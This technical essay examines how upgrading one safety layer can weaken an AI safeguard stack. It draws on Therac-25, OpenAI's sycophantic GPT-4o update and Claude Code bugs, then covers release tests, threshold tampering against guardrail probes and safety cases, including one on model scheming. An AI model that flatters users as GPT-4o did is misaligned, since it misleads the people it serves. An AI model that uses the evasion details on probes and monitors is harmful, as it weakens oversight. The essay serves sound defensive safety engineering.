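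On the Therac-20, separate hardware circuits monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on in this situation, so the only symptom was a blown fuse or a tripped breaker. At the University of Chicago, which taught students on a Therac-20, these shutdowns happened up to three times a week whenever a new class started, and then stopped for months. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. The shutdowns had occurred ever since the university acquired the machine, but nobody had connected them to the software.

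AECL's engineers reused Therac-20 routines to handle the Therac-25's electron mode. Leveson writes in *Safeware* that the company decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware protection because the computer could monitor the machine. AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

The machine in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" by mistake and quickly changed it to "e". The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. It often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. Simulations later suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later.

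AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. It happened only if they typed quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineers also failed to reproduce it until Hager told them about the speed. Finding the trigger had taken about three weeks from the first accident in Tyler, and a second fatal accident had happened in that time. Frank Borger, the physicist in Chicago, needed two months to establish that the same fault was blowing his fuses.

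Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on this one fault. They think the basic mistakes were poor software engineering and building a machine that depended on software for its safety. Both explanations support keeping an independent barrier, but independence is easy to lose. Three decades later, Leveson observes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

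An earlier repair had also made people less likely to recognise an overdose. In September 1985, after an accident in Hamilton, AECL modified the Therac-25 and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. Hospital staff investigated the blocking trays, her chemotherapy and the wires in her heating pad as possible causes. Their physicist later wrote that, because AECL had just added safety devices, they did not believe the machine was responsible. AECL also told them that the machine could not have caused the burns. The staff did not conclude that she had been overdosed until about a year later, after a second accident at the same hospital.

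### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI published its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

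OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Testing each change separately could miss this effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original rewards favour an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.40 points, and that each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.15 towards flattery. The honest answer still scores 0.25 higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher after all three.

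The causal account is OpenAI's own inference. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment", says that each change "may have played a part", and reports no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reproduced in a post on OpenAI's community forum (2025), OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, but only the later one describes an interaction between signals.

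OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the rollout, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

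In this case, user ratings were part of the new training signal, and approval from users was also part of the evidence for releasing the model. An update that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well on that test.

### A bug that a display change hid

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two relevant faults in its coding tool. On 26 March 2026, the company changed how the tool handles sessions that have been idle for more than an hour. To save time and money, the tool was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made it do so on every later turn as well. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

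An unrelated change to how the tool displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when testing the version that customers used. A separate internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and two other changes were lowering quality for different users at different times. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

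Users in the unprotected sessions, rather than a repair, exposed this bug. But the display change had unintentionally protected the other sessions. If an engineer had reverted it for an unrelated reason, the bug would have appeared in most command-line sessions at once, and the reversion would have looked like the cause.

The other fault came from an attempt to shorten what Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. Anthropic says the model's long output made it better at hard problems but used more computing. On 16 April the company added an instruction to the prompt to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

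Anthropic does not claim that the long answers had been compensating for some weakness in the model's reasoning. Opus 4.7 was the unusually wordy model, but the older Opus 4.6 lost the same 3%, which weakens the case for that explanation. Anthropic also says that the instruction did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt.

### Compensation or a missing barrier

The cases differ in what had kept the fault harmless or out of sight, and therefore in which test could have found it.

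| Case | What limited or hid the fault | Type | Test that could have found it before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology classifiers | The missing logs hid the gap | Removed barrier | Known harmful requests sent through every route |
| Therac-25 | Hardware circuits on the Therac-20 | Removed barrier | Layer-off test of the Therac-20 software, with fast corrections |
| GPT-4o update | The primary reward signal, in OpenAI's view | Weakened barrier | Sycophancy test of the combined update, then without each change |
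| Claude Code, lost reasoning | An unrelated display change | Accidental masking | Idle sessions tested with the display change on and off |
| Claude Code, length limit | Possibly the model's long answers | Possible compensation | Broad tests with each line of the prompt removed in turn |

None of these is as clear an example of compensating errors as the Max Planck model. The Therac-20's circuits worked correctly, and so did OpenAI's primary reward signal, as far as the company can tell. The distinction affects the remedy, because a developer who loses a working barrier can restore it and then repair the fault behind it without hurry. If two errors had been cancelling each other, restoring the old version also restores a known error, and a lasting solution requires correcting both.

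The tests in the table are easier to choose now that the causes are known. Anthropic's staff would have had no particular reason to test an idle session together with a display setting. But two of the cases had warning signs that did not depend on guessing the right test. Some of OpenAI's testers had said the model felt wrong, and in Chicago the fuses blew each time a new class sat down at the machine.

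## How to test and release an improved layer

In most of these cases, people learned which test would have helped only after something had gone wrong. Someone replacing a layer cannot know in advance which fault the old layer was hiding, but they can compare the old and new stacks case by case and examine everything that only the old stack stops. They should do this before adjusting any other layer, to isolate the replacement's effect, and again after any adjustments.

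### Predictions and release rules

The developer first writes down which cases they expect the new layer to gain and lose. For the precise filter, they would predict that it lets through 2,430 more harmless requests and 150 more harmful ones, and that the next layer misses 60 of the 150. The developer also sets limits for release before seeing the results, because afterward it would be too easy to choose limits that the new layer happens to meet. One limit might be that the stack must not lose any request about nerve agents.

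Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a fixed release rule at the security company Sangfor. Its guard model is a classifier that screens chatbot requests and answers, and the company retrains it when a new kind of attack gets through. A new version goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score is F1, which combines misses and false alarms (here as a percentage):

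F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

A combined score such as F1 can hide a serious change. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, a guard that misses 20 harmful requests and raises 80 false alarms has an F1 of 95.1. If a new version misses 80 and raises 20 false alarms, F1 falls only to 94.8, although four times as many harmful requests get through.

Sangfor's rule also covers only threats that the company has already trained against. When Sangfor taught the guard to recognise misinformation about territorial claims, the guard's score on a published attack that uses mathematical notation fell from 78.2 to 70.8. Sangfor had not yet trained against that kind of attack, and it raised the score to 92.4 four versions later. Because Sangfor compares each version only with the one before it, small losses could add up over many releases. That did not happen with the first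 threat, on which every later version scored above 95.

### Running both versions

The next step is to run the old and new layers in shadow mode on the same inputs and record every other layer's verdicts. If the new layer changes the model's answers, the output classifier has to check both sets.

Live traffic and labelled test cases measure different kinds of error. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's new classifiers in shadow on production traffic. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of it, compared with a reported 0.38% for the earlier system. Nearly all such traffic is harmless, so these rates mainly measure false alarms. To measure misses, the developer needs a separate set of cases that people have labelled as harmful.

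Verdicts can also change when every layer stays the same. Yang found that showing AI judges one action at a time instead of ten changed about one verdict in ten. One judge, recorded as the same version both times, raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in another that presented the tasks differently. The developer should therefore keep the test conditions identical and run the old stack twice. Disagreements between the two runs show how many apparent gains and losses to expect from chance alone.

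### The paired table

The developer then sorts the harmful requests by how each stack handled them. In this invented example, both stacks receive the same 5,000 requests.

| | New stack stops | New stack misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old stack stops | 4,922 | 18 | 4,940 |
| Old stack misses | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Total | 4,955 | 45 | 5,000 |

The new stack misses 45 requests instead of 60, but the old stack stopped 18 of those 45, and someone should read all 18. If 12 of them are requests for help making a toxin, spread over several messages, and most of the 33 requests that only the new stack stops are clumsy attempts at fraud, few people would call the new stack safer.

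For each case that the old stack stopped and the new one lets through, testers need to find out which layer used to stop it and whether that layer was supposed to. Some of these cases may be harmless requests that were mislabelled, and the new stack is right to let them through. If several of the others share a topic, language or style of wording, there are probably more like them outside the test set.

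Only the 51 requests on which the stacks disagree show which one stops more. If neither were better overall, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 33 would occur about one time in twenty, so the evidence for an average improvement is modest, even with 5,000 cases. Real differences can be much larger. When Yang compared two versions of one Anthropic judge on 560 dangerous actions, the older version caught 72 that the newer one missed, and missed 15 that the newer one caught. The test conditions also differed, but Yang attributes most of the newer version's extra misses to the model.

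A second table for harmless cases shows which false alarms the new layer removes and which it adds.

### Why net scores hide losses

The 18 lost requests are negative flips, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured in image classifiers. The paper compared two networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If those differences split evenly, switching from one network to the other would break 5.2% of cases without changing accuracy. Replacing an old network with a far better one still broke about 3%.

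A year earlier, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had proposed a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the paired table, the new version keeps 4,922 of the old version's 4,940 correct answers, or 99.6%. This share can be far lower. When Bansal and colleagues used 5,000 examples instead of 200 to train a classifier that predicts deaths in hospital, the new version ranked patients better overall but kept only 40% of the old version's correct answers.

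They also tested how such losses affect people. Online workers used advice from an AI system to decide whether objects were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and could avoid the risk by working out the answer themselves for no reward. Halfway through 150 rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers whose updated system made new kinds of mistakes did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust it. A stack's developer should therefore tell human reviewers what has changed and measure again what they miss.

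Both groups tried to reduce negative flips by adding a training penalty for getting worse on cases the old version got right. Yan and colleagues' best penalty cut the flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. In a stack, it would make sense to penalize flips most on cases the other layers miss, since those are the flips that let harm through.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports negative flips (new errors on inputs the old version got right) in text classifiers after even the slightest changes to training, and *ELODI* (2022) notes that these include confident mistakes. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict which answers an update breaks. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' output probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics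 and programming.

An update can make a case less secure even if both stacks stop it. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that still classify an example correctly but make it easier for an attacker to change the result. The paired table should therefore include reworded and disguised versions of important requests. It should also separate common harms from new ones, because *Poly-Guard* (2025) warns that guard models may forget familiar risks as they learn to cover others.

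### Resetting thresholds and testing again

After examining the losses, the developer may need to set new thresholds for the other layers. A check that ignores thresholds will not show that they need changing. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that, in one case, a model update raised a probe's false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet a standard measure of how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones did not change by more than 0.006 in any of the main comparisons. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

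In that study, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where the researchers tried it. This needed no new labels, but it did not always restore the catch rate. After one update, the probe caught 62.6% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 71.3% before.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With a target of 1%, the threshold is set so that the probe flags about ten of the 1,000 prompts. An attacker who slips in ten harmful prompts with very high scores can make those the ten that are flagged, which raises the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. In the experiment, the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

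After resetting the thresholds, the developer fills in the paired table again with cases that were not used to set them. Thresholds chosen to stop the 18 lost requests will stop those 18, so new cases are needed to show whether the repair works on similar requests. Layer-off and shift tests can show whether the new stack has a new hidden dependence.

### How many cases to test

If each harmful case has a probability p of getting past every layer, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below p at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so:

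n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a loss affects a small share p of cases, testing about 3/p randomly chosen cases gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Joint miss rate to rule out, or share of cases lost | Harmful cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the layers jointly miss none of about 600 harmful test cases, the result supports a joint miss rate below 0.5%. If they miss one, the developer needs about 950 cases to support the same limit. To have a 95% chance of seeing a loss that affects 0.2% of cases at least once, the developer needs about 1,500 cases. A test with only 600 would miss it 30% of the time.

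These numbers apply separately to each kind of harm that matters. If requests about one dangerous pathogen make up 1% of a 1,500-case test, the test contains only 15 of them. Even if the safeguards stop all 15, the true miss rate for that pathogen could still be as high as 18%. Adding paraphrases helps less than it seems to, because 600 versions of 20 requests are not 600 independent cases.

Even a very low miss rate may be too high for a severe harm. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a stack with a joint miss rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Random samples of practical size cannot rule out such rates for every rare, severe harm. For these harms, the developer can require the new stack to stop every known case that the old one stopped, and can pay experts to attack the assembled stack. If neither gives enough assurance, the developer can keep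 the old layer running alongside the new one to block such requests.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the new layer a small share of traffic first and more as results come in. It can quickly expose false alarms, crashes and unexpected interactions, but it is a weak test for rare misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a first stage of a million requests would contain about 100 harmful ones. If the new layer caused the system to miss an additional 0.2% of harmful requests, that stage would probably include none of those misses. It would take 15 million requests to include 1,500 harmful ones, enough to expect about three of these misses, and someone would still have to notice them.

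If the old layer keeps running in shadow after the switch, reviewers can sample the live requests that only it would have blocked. These requests show the change's effect on real use, and reviewers looking for harm have far less to read than if they sampled all traffic.

A rollback has to restore everything that changed. If the developer restores the old filter but leaves the other layers at their new thresholds, the system runs a third combination that nobody has tested. Sangfor trains every version of its guard from the same base model instead of building on the last version, so it can discard a failed one completely. A rollback also takes time (about a day for OpenAI's update to GPT-4o) and cannot retract harmful answers the system has already given.

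### Changes nobody announced

Developers don't always know that a layer has changed. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in each response naming the model that produced it.

The older version of the judge model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one set of cases and 32% in another, so comparing results on the two sets would partly have meant comparing two different models. Yang had planned to analyse only the batches from the more common version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions. Yang instead reported all the batches, gave separate results for each version and disclosed the change of plan.

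Many developers call a model by an alias, a general name that the provider can point at a newer version. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that all nine providers it examined offered dated or other versioned names, but only two published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that a model's weights, prompts and safety filters can all change behind an alias, and recommends naming a fixed version and changing it only through a formal process.

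Developers can also check for changes to a model from outside, through its API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that repeatedly sends prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even tiny changes to a model. It costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and the researchers tried it on 131 services from 34 providers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that someone still has to decide how much change is tolerable. For a safeguard, it makes sense to treat the change as a new layer and fill in the paired table.

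The provider may have withdrawn the old version of a layer by the time the developer compares it with the new one, so the developer may have only the old version's logged verdicts to use.

| What to log for each layer and request | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Version requested and version that answered | A silent switch between models |
| Time, and a digital fingerprint of the instructions and input | A changed prompt or different test conditions |
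| Score, threshold and verdict, including shadow verdicts | A threshold that no longer fits |
| Errors and refusals, and what the system did next | Protection that comes from a default |
| Product, final decision and any reviewer's verdict | A route on which a layer is off |

The developer should also regularly run a fixed, secret set of labelled harmful prompts. In the study of frozen probes, the researchers simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and used it to weaken detection of one category of harm. Checks on the probe's ranking and false alarms did not reveal the change, but labelled prompts from that category did. Labelled prompts can reveal this kind of change only in the categories they cover.

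### When a good fix weakens the stack

If tests show that the new layer is better but the whole stack is worse, the developer can delay the new layer, release it together with a second fix, or release it and keep part of the old error as a declared temporary safeguard. The crude filter example shows how these options compare. Suppose that under the last option the developer keeps the old broad block only for the most dangerous subjects, and that this stops 75 of the 150 newly released harmful requests and 400 of the 2,430 harmless ones.

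| Choice | Joint misses, of 1,000 harmful requests | Blocked by the filter, of 9,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the precise filter | 40 | 2,700 |
| Release it alone | 100 | 270 |
| Release it with a second layer that catches 84% | 40 | 270 |
| Release it and keep part of the old block | 70 | 670 |

Delaying the release is simple and adds no new risk. But for each harmful request that the delay stops, the crude filter turns away about 40 harmless ones. The second layer also stays weak, and attackers can still get past the filter by rewording their requests.

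False alarms can also limit where a safeguard is used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first system wrongly refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, compared with 0.05% for the new one. Cunningham and colleagues report that these refusals and the computing power the first system needed limited its use. A developer who holds back a more precise layer may therefore leave other products without any such layer.

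A joint fix is the only choice in the table that keeps both numbers low. It resembles the Max Planck team's decision to keep its corrections and retune the rest of the model. Nushi and colleagues explain that when two components depend closely on each other, correcting one may achieve nothing until the other is corrected too. That was not the main pattern in their captioning system, where correcting all three components together gained 29.1 percentage points, little more than the 27.5-point sum of the separate gains.

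The main objection to fixing two layers together is that it takes longer and makes new problems harder to trace. The developer should test all four combinations of old and new layers, since the second fix may also remove some hidden protection. How long users wait depends on the fault. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's automated process adapts its guard to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The process handled 14 of 15 threats in two months, but failed twice on the other, an attack in less common languages, and passed it to people.

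Keeping only part of the old block immediately lifts the restrictions for most users and reserves the extra protection for the most serious harms. The remaining block still hinders people with legitimate work in those subjects, such as vaccine researchers. It is also easy to leave in place indefinitely, and other layers may come to depend on it. The developer should therefore name someone responsible for it, set an end date and state which test the second layer must pass before the block is removed.

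Severe harms justify keeping the temporary block until the second fix is ready. Delaying the whole release makes more sense when that fix is days away, or when the old layer's useful errors are too scattered to keep separately. If the lost cases involve only minor harm, the developer may reasonably release the new layer alone, because turning away thousands of legitimate requests to stop a few dozen harmful ones is hard to defend.

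## What a safety case should require when a layer changes

Whichever option a developer chooses depends on a claim about how much harm the new stack will stop. Safety engineers set out such claims, and the reasons for believing them, in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which introduced it in 1965. Carmakers and hospitals now use it too. AI developers have used it since 2024, mostly to argue that a new model is safe to release. They have said less about what happens to the argument when someone later replaces a safeguard.

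### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the stack lets through no more than 0.5% of harmful requests". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

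Suppose that one layer misses 10% of harmful requests, another misses 5%, and a safety case claims that together they miss 0.5%. The two miss rates are the evidence, and the argument is that they can be multiplied, which is true only if the layers fail independently. A case that cites the two rates as direct support for the claim leaves out the one step that is likely to be wrong. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published template about cyberattacks, where evidence supports a claim with no argument connecting them.

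A good case also lists and answers the doubts that could overturn it, which safety engineers call defeaters. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, a case is complete when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. The obvious defeater for the 0.5% claim is that the two layers miss the same requests. The developer can answer it by measuring the overlap, or can make a weaker claim that holds regardless of the overlap.

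### One published case for several safeguards

The example by Clymer and colleagues is the fullest published safety case for a stack of safeguards. Its top claim is that an assistant with safeguards does not raise a chosen risk above a set threshold. As evidence, a red team attacks the refusals and the classifiers together, and the developer records how long the attackers take to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer doesn't have to multiply the layers' miss rates, because the red team will get through sooner if two layers share a weakness.

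The developer then converts that time into risk. If a person needs r answers and would get Q of them a day from an unprotected model, the work takes r/Q days. If evading the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then:

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

Someone who needs 40 answers and gets two a day from the unprotected model would finish in 20 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, the same work would take 80, and many people would give up before then.

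Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. During the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long a ban delays someone by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

In this example, the developer updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours to deal with newly discovered jailbreaks, and the red team keeps attacking after release. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to correct it. Clymer and colleagues justify the one-month period with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. They acknowledge that a month would be too long for a harm that someone could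 cause within days.

For judging changes to a layer, the weakest part of the case is its last main claim, that the safeguards will be kept in place "or improved" for the whole deployment. The evidence is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards. An improvement therefore counts as safe without further argument, although the precise filter and the retrained layer B were both improvements by their own tests. The case makes a separate claim about account bans, but none about the refusals alone, either classifier alone, or the overlap between layers. The red team would probably notice a large loss of protection. But the developer can go through about 30 versions of the stack in a month, and without records for each layer it would struggle to tell which version caused the loss.

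### What templates and reviewers say about updates

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, want the safety case to change with the system. They propose software that updates the case after every round of design or testing and keeps each risk linked to the control meant to reduce it and to the test results. A registry would store the approved versions so that auditors can trace what changed. They also point out that many applications run on a model another company maintains. When that company updates the model without notice, the approved configuration no longer exists, even though the application's owner changed nothing.

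Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on release. In established practice, a case begins with development, continues until engineers retire the system, and analyses both the whole system and its components. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the safety argument. They also criticise proposals to write separate cases for separate stages, such as a model's initial training, because the stages affect one another. The same objection applies to writing a separate case for each layer. Layer B's case would have become stronger after retraining, even though the number of harmful requests getting past both layers nearly quadrupled.

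A third document, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reports six outside reviewers' assessments of an existing safety case. Google DeepMind published that case in 2025 to argue that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the case, a model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one.

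The reviewers complained that DeepMind had not made clear whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails, so a reader could not tell whether replacing a guardrail would affect the safety case. DeepMind tests its models regularly, and if one stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next test are below the threshold too. This worried the reviewers because developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the case assumes are weak. They recommend that a case justify how long it remains valid and state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

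The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They cite both cases against DeepMind's assumption about stealth. In both, the harm began when the usual checks let through a change to one part of a system.

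### When developers must reopen a report

The clearest current commitments to update a safety report are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the legal briefing *EU AI Act* (2025). In the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

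Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For models that fall under the AI Act, it promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations at certain points, such as when it releases an updated model.

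Replacing a crude filter with a precise one fits none of those examples, because the model, its capabilities and its uses stay the same. The general test could still cover the replacement, but only if someone realises that the justification depended on the old filter's false alarms. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, so the new filter might not prompt one.

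OpenAI has since gone further in its own practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, as EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

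OpenAI's stack of safeguards also changes as a model moves from research to internal use to public release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's training alone to prevent harm. When employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behavior, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, investigations of suspicious users become more important.

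Moving a model from research to staff use removes a layer, the isolated environment, even if nobody changes the other safeguards. A monitor that performed well inside that environment may have had little to catch there, so its results are weak evidence about the next stage. OpenAI's review between stages is a sensible time to ask which results still apply, but it does not cover changes within a stage, such as a new threshold on a classifier already protecting the public.

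### Requirements for a layered case

The failures in the previous sections suggest six things that a safety case for a stack should contain.

| The case should contain | Failure it prevents | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about the whole stack as well as one about each layer | A better layer hides a weaker stack | Verdicts from every layer and from the assembled stack on the same harmful cases |
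| Measured overlap or, without it, the lowest miss rate of any layer as the limit | Multiplying miss rates makes the stack look too safe | A count of joint misses, with an allowance for sampling error |
| A record of what each layer relies on, including undesigned protection | Someone removes protection that nobody had listed | Layer-off tests, and a review of why each layer blocked what it did |
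| Triggers that include changes to thresholds, suppliers and routes | A layer changes and nobody reopens the case | Logs that show any difference from the versions and settings in the case |
| An expiry rule for results that depend on a neighbouring layer | Old results support a stack that no longer exists | A list, for each result, of the versions and settings it depended on |
| An explanation of any result that improves unexpectedly | A hidden error or a broken test passes for progress | A further test whose result could have disproved the explanation |

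Published guidance already covers part of this. Feakins and colleagues ask for analysis of both the system and its components, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case ask developers to list their doubts and say what would invalidate the argument. Lee and colleagues link the safety case to test results and warn about suppliers, while OpenAI reopens its report when the report's basis no longer holds. The other requirements are proposals that follow from measurements of real safeguards: overlap data or a limit that assumes nothing about overlap, the record of undesigned protection, the explicit trigger for thresholds, the expiry rule for neighbouring layers, and the duty to explain good news.

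The record of dependencies can be short. For the crude filter, it might state that 150 of the 900 harmful test requests the filter blocks are stopped only because they contain laboratory terms. It would also state that the second layer misses about 40% of what it receives, and that the protection will disappear if anyone shortens the list of terms or if attackers reword their requests. An engineer who planned to narrow the filter would then know to strengthen the second layer first. OpenAI's emergency stop for research models shows what kind of detail is useful. The stop acts on the servers that run the models, so it does not depend on whether each researcher's program has a stop function, and the models' output also halts if the control system fails.

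The expiry rule works best when each result lists what it depends on, because a change then cancels only the results it could affect. In Clymer and colleagues' example of account bans, the time needed to replace a banned account depends on the identity checks, so that result still holds with a new classifier. The number of bans an attacker would receive depends on how many requests the classifier flags, so the developer has to measure it again. Similarly, a new request filter cancels the old count of joint misses and the human reviewers' miss rate, since different cases will now reach them. The output classifier's miss rate on the full set of harmful cases still holds, provided the classifier receives the same material and keeps its threshold.

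Developers usually investigate results that get worse. If they accept every result that gets better, they will notice only the errors that add up and leave those that cancel in place. Climate modellers face the same temptation to stop adjusting a model when it appears to match the past well. A safety case can counter this by requiring developers to predict a range before each test and explain any result outside it, whether better or worse. For instance, a supplier's update that sharply reduces false alarms may also increase misses.

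### One claim before, during and after a change

Here is how the requirements would apply to the two layers, a request filter that misses 10% of harmful requests and an output classifier that misses 5%. The developer has run each layer separately on a full set of harmful biology requests, and both percentages include an allowance for sampling error.

| | Before the change | New filter live, retest unfinished | After the retest |
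|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the filter | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Missed by the classifier | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Missed by both, if independent | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Joint misses found by testing | No data | No data | 38 of 5,000 |
| Most the case may claim | At most 5% | At most 5% | At most 1% |

Before the change, the safety case would claim that the filter and the classifier together let through at most 5% of harmful biology requests like those in the test set. The argument is that a request can get through only if the classifier misses it, and the classifier misses at most 5%. This assumes that the classifier runs on every route to the model and keeps its present version and threshold. The one open doubt is that nobody has measured the overlap between the filter and the classifier, so the 5% limit includes no reduction for the filter.

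The developer then releases a new filter that misses only 6%. The claim stays at 5% because the classifier's miss rate, the lower of the two, has not changed. But the wording should change to: "Results that depended on the old filter expired when the new one went live. The classifier's result still stands because the filter does not alter what the classifier receives. Together they let through at most 5%." If the developer had also loosened the classifier's threshold, the classifier's result would have expired too. Only the new filter's result would then be current, and the claim would weaken to 6% even though the filter had improved.

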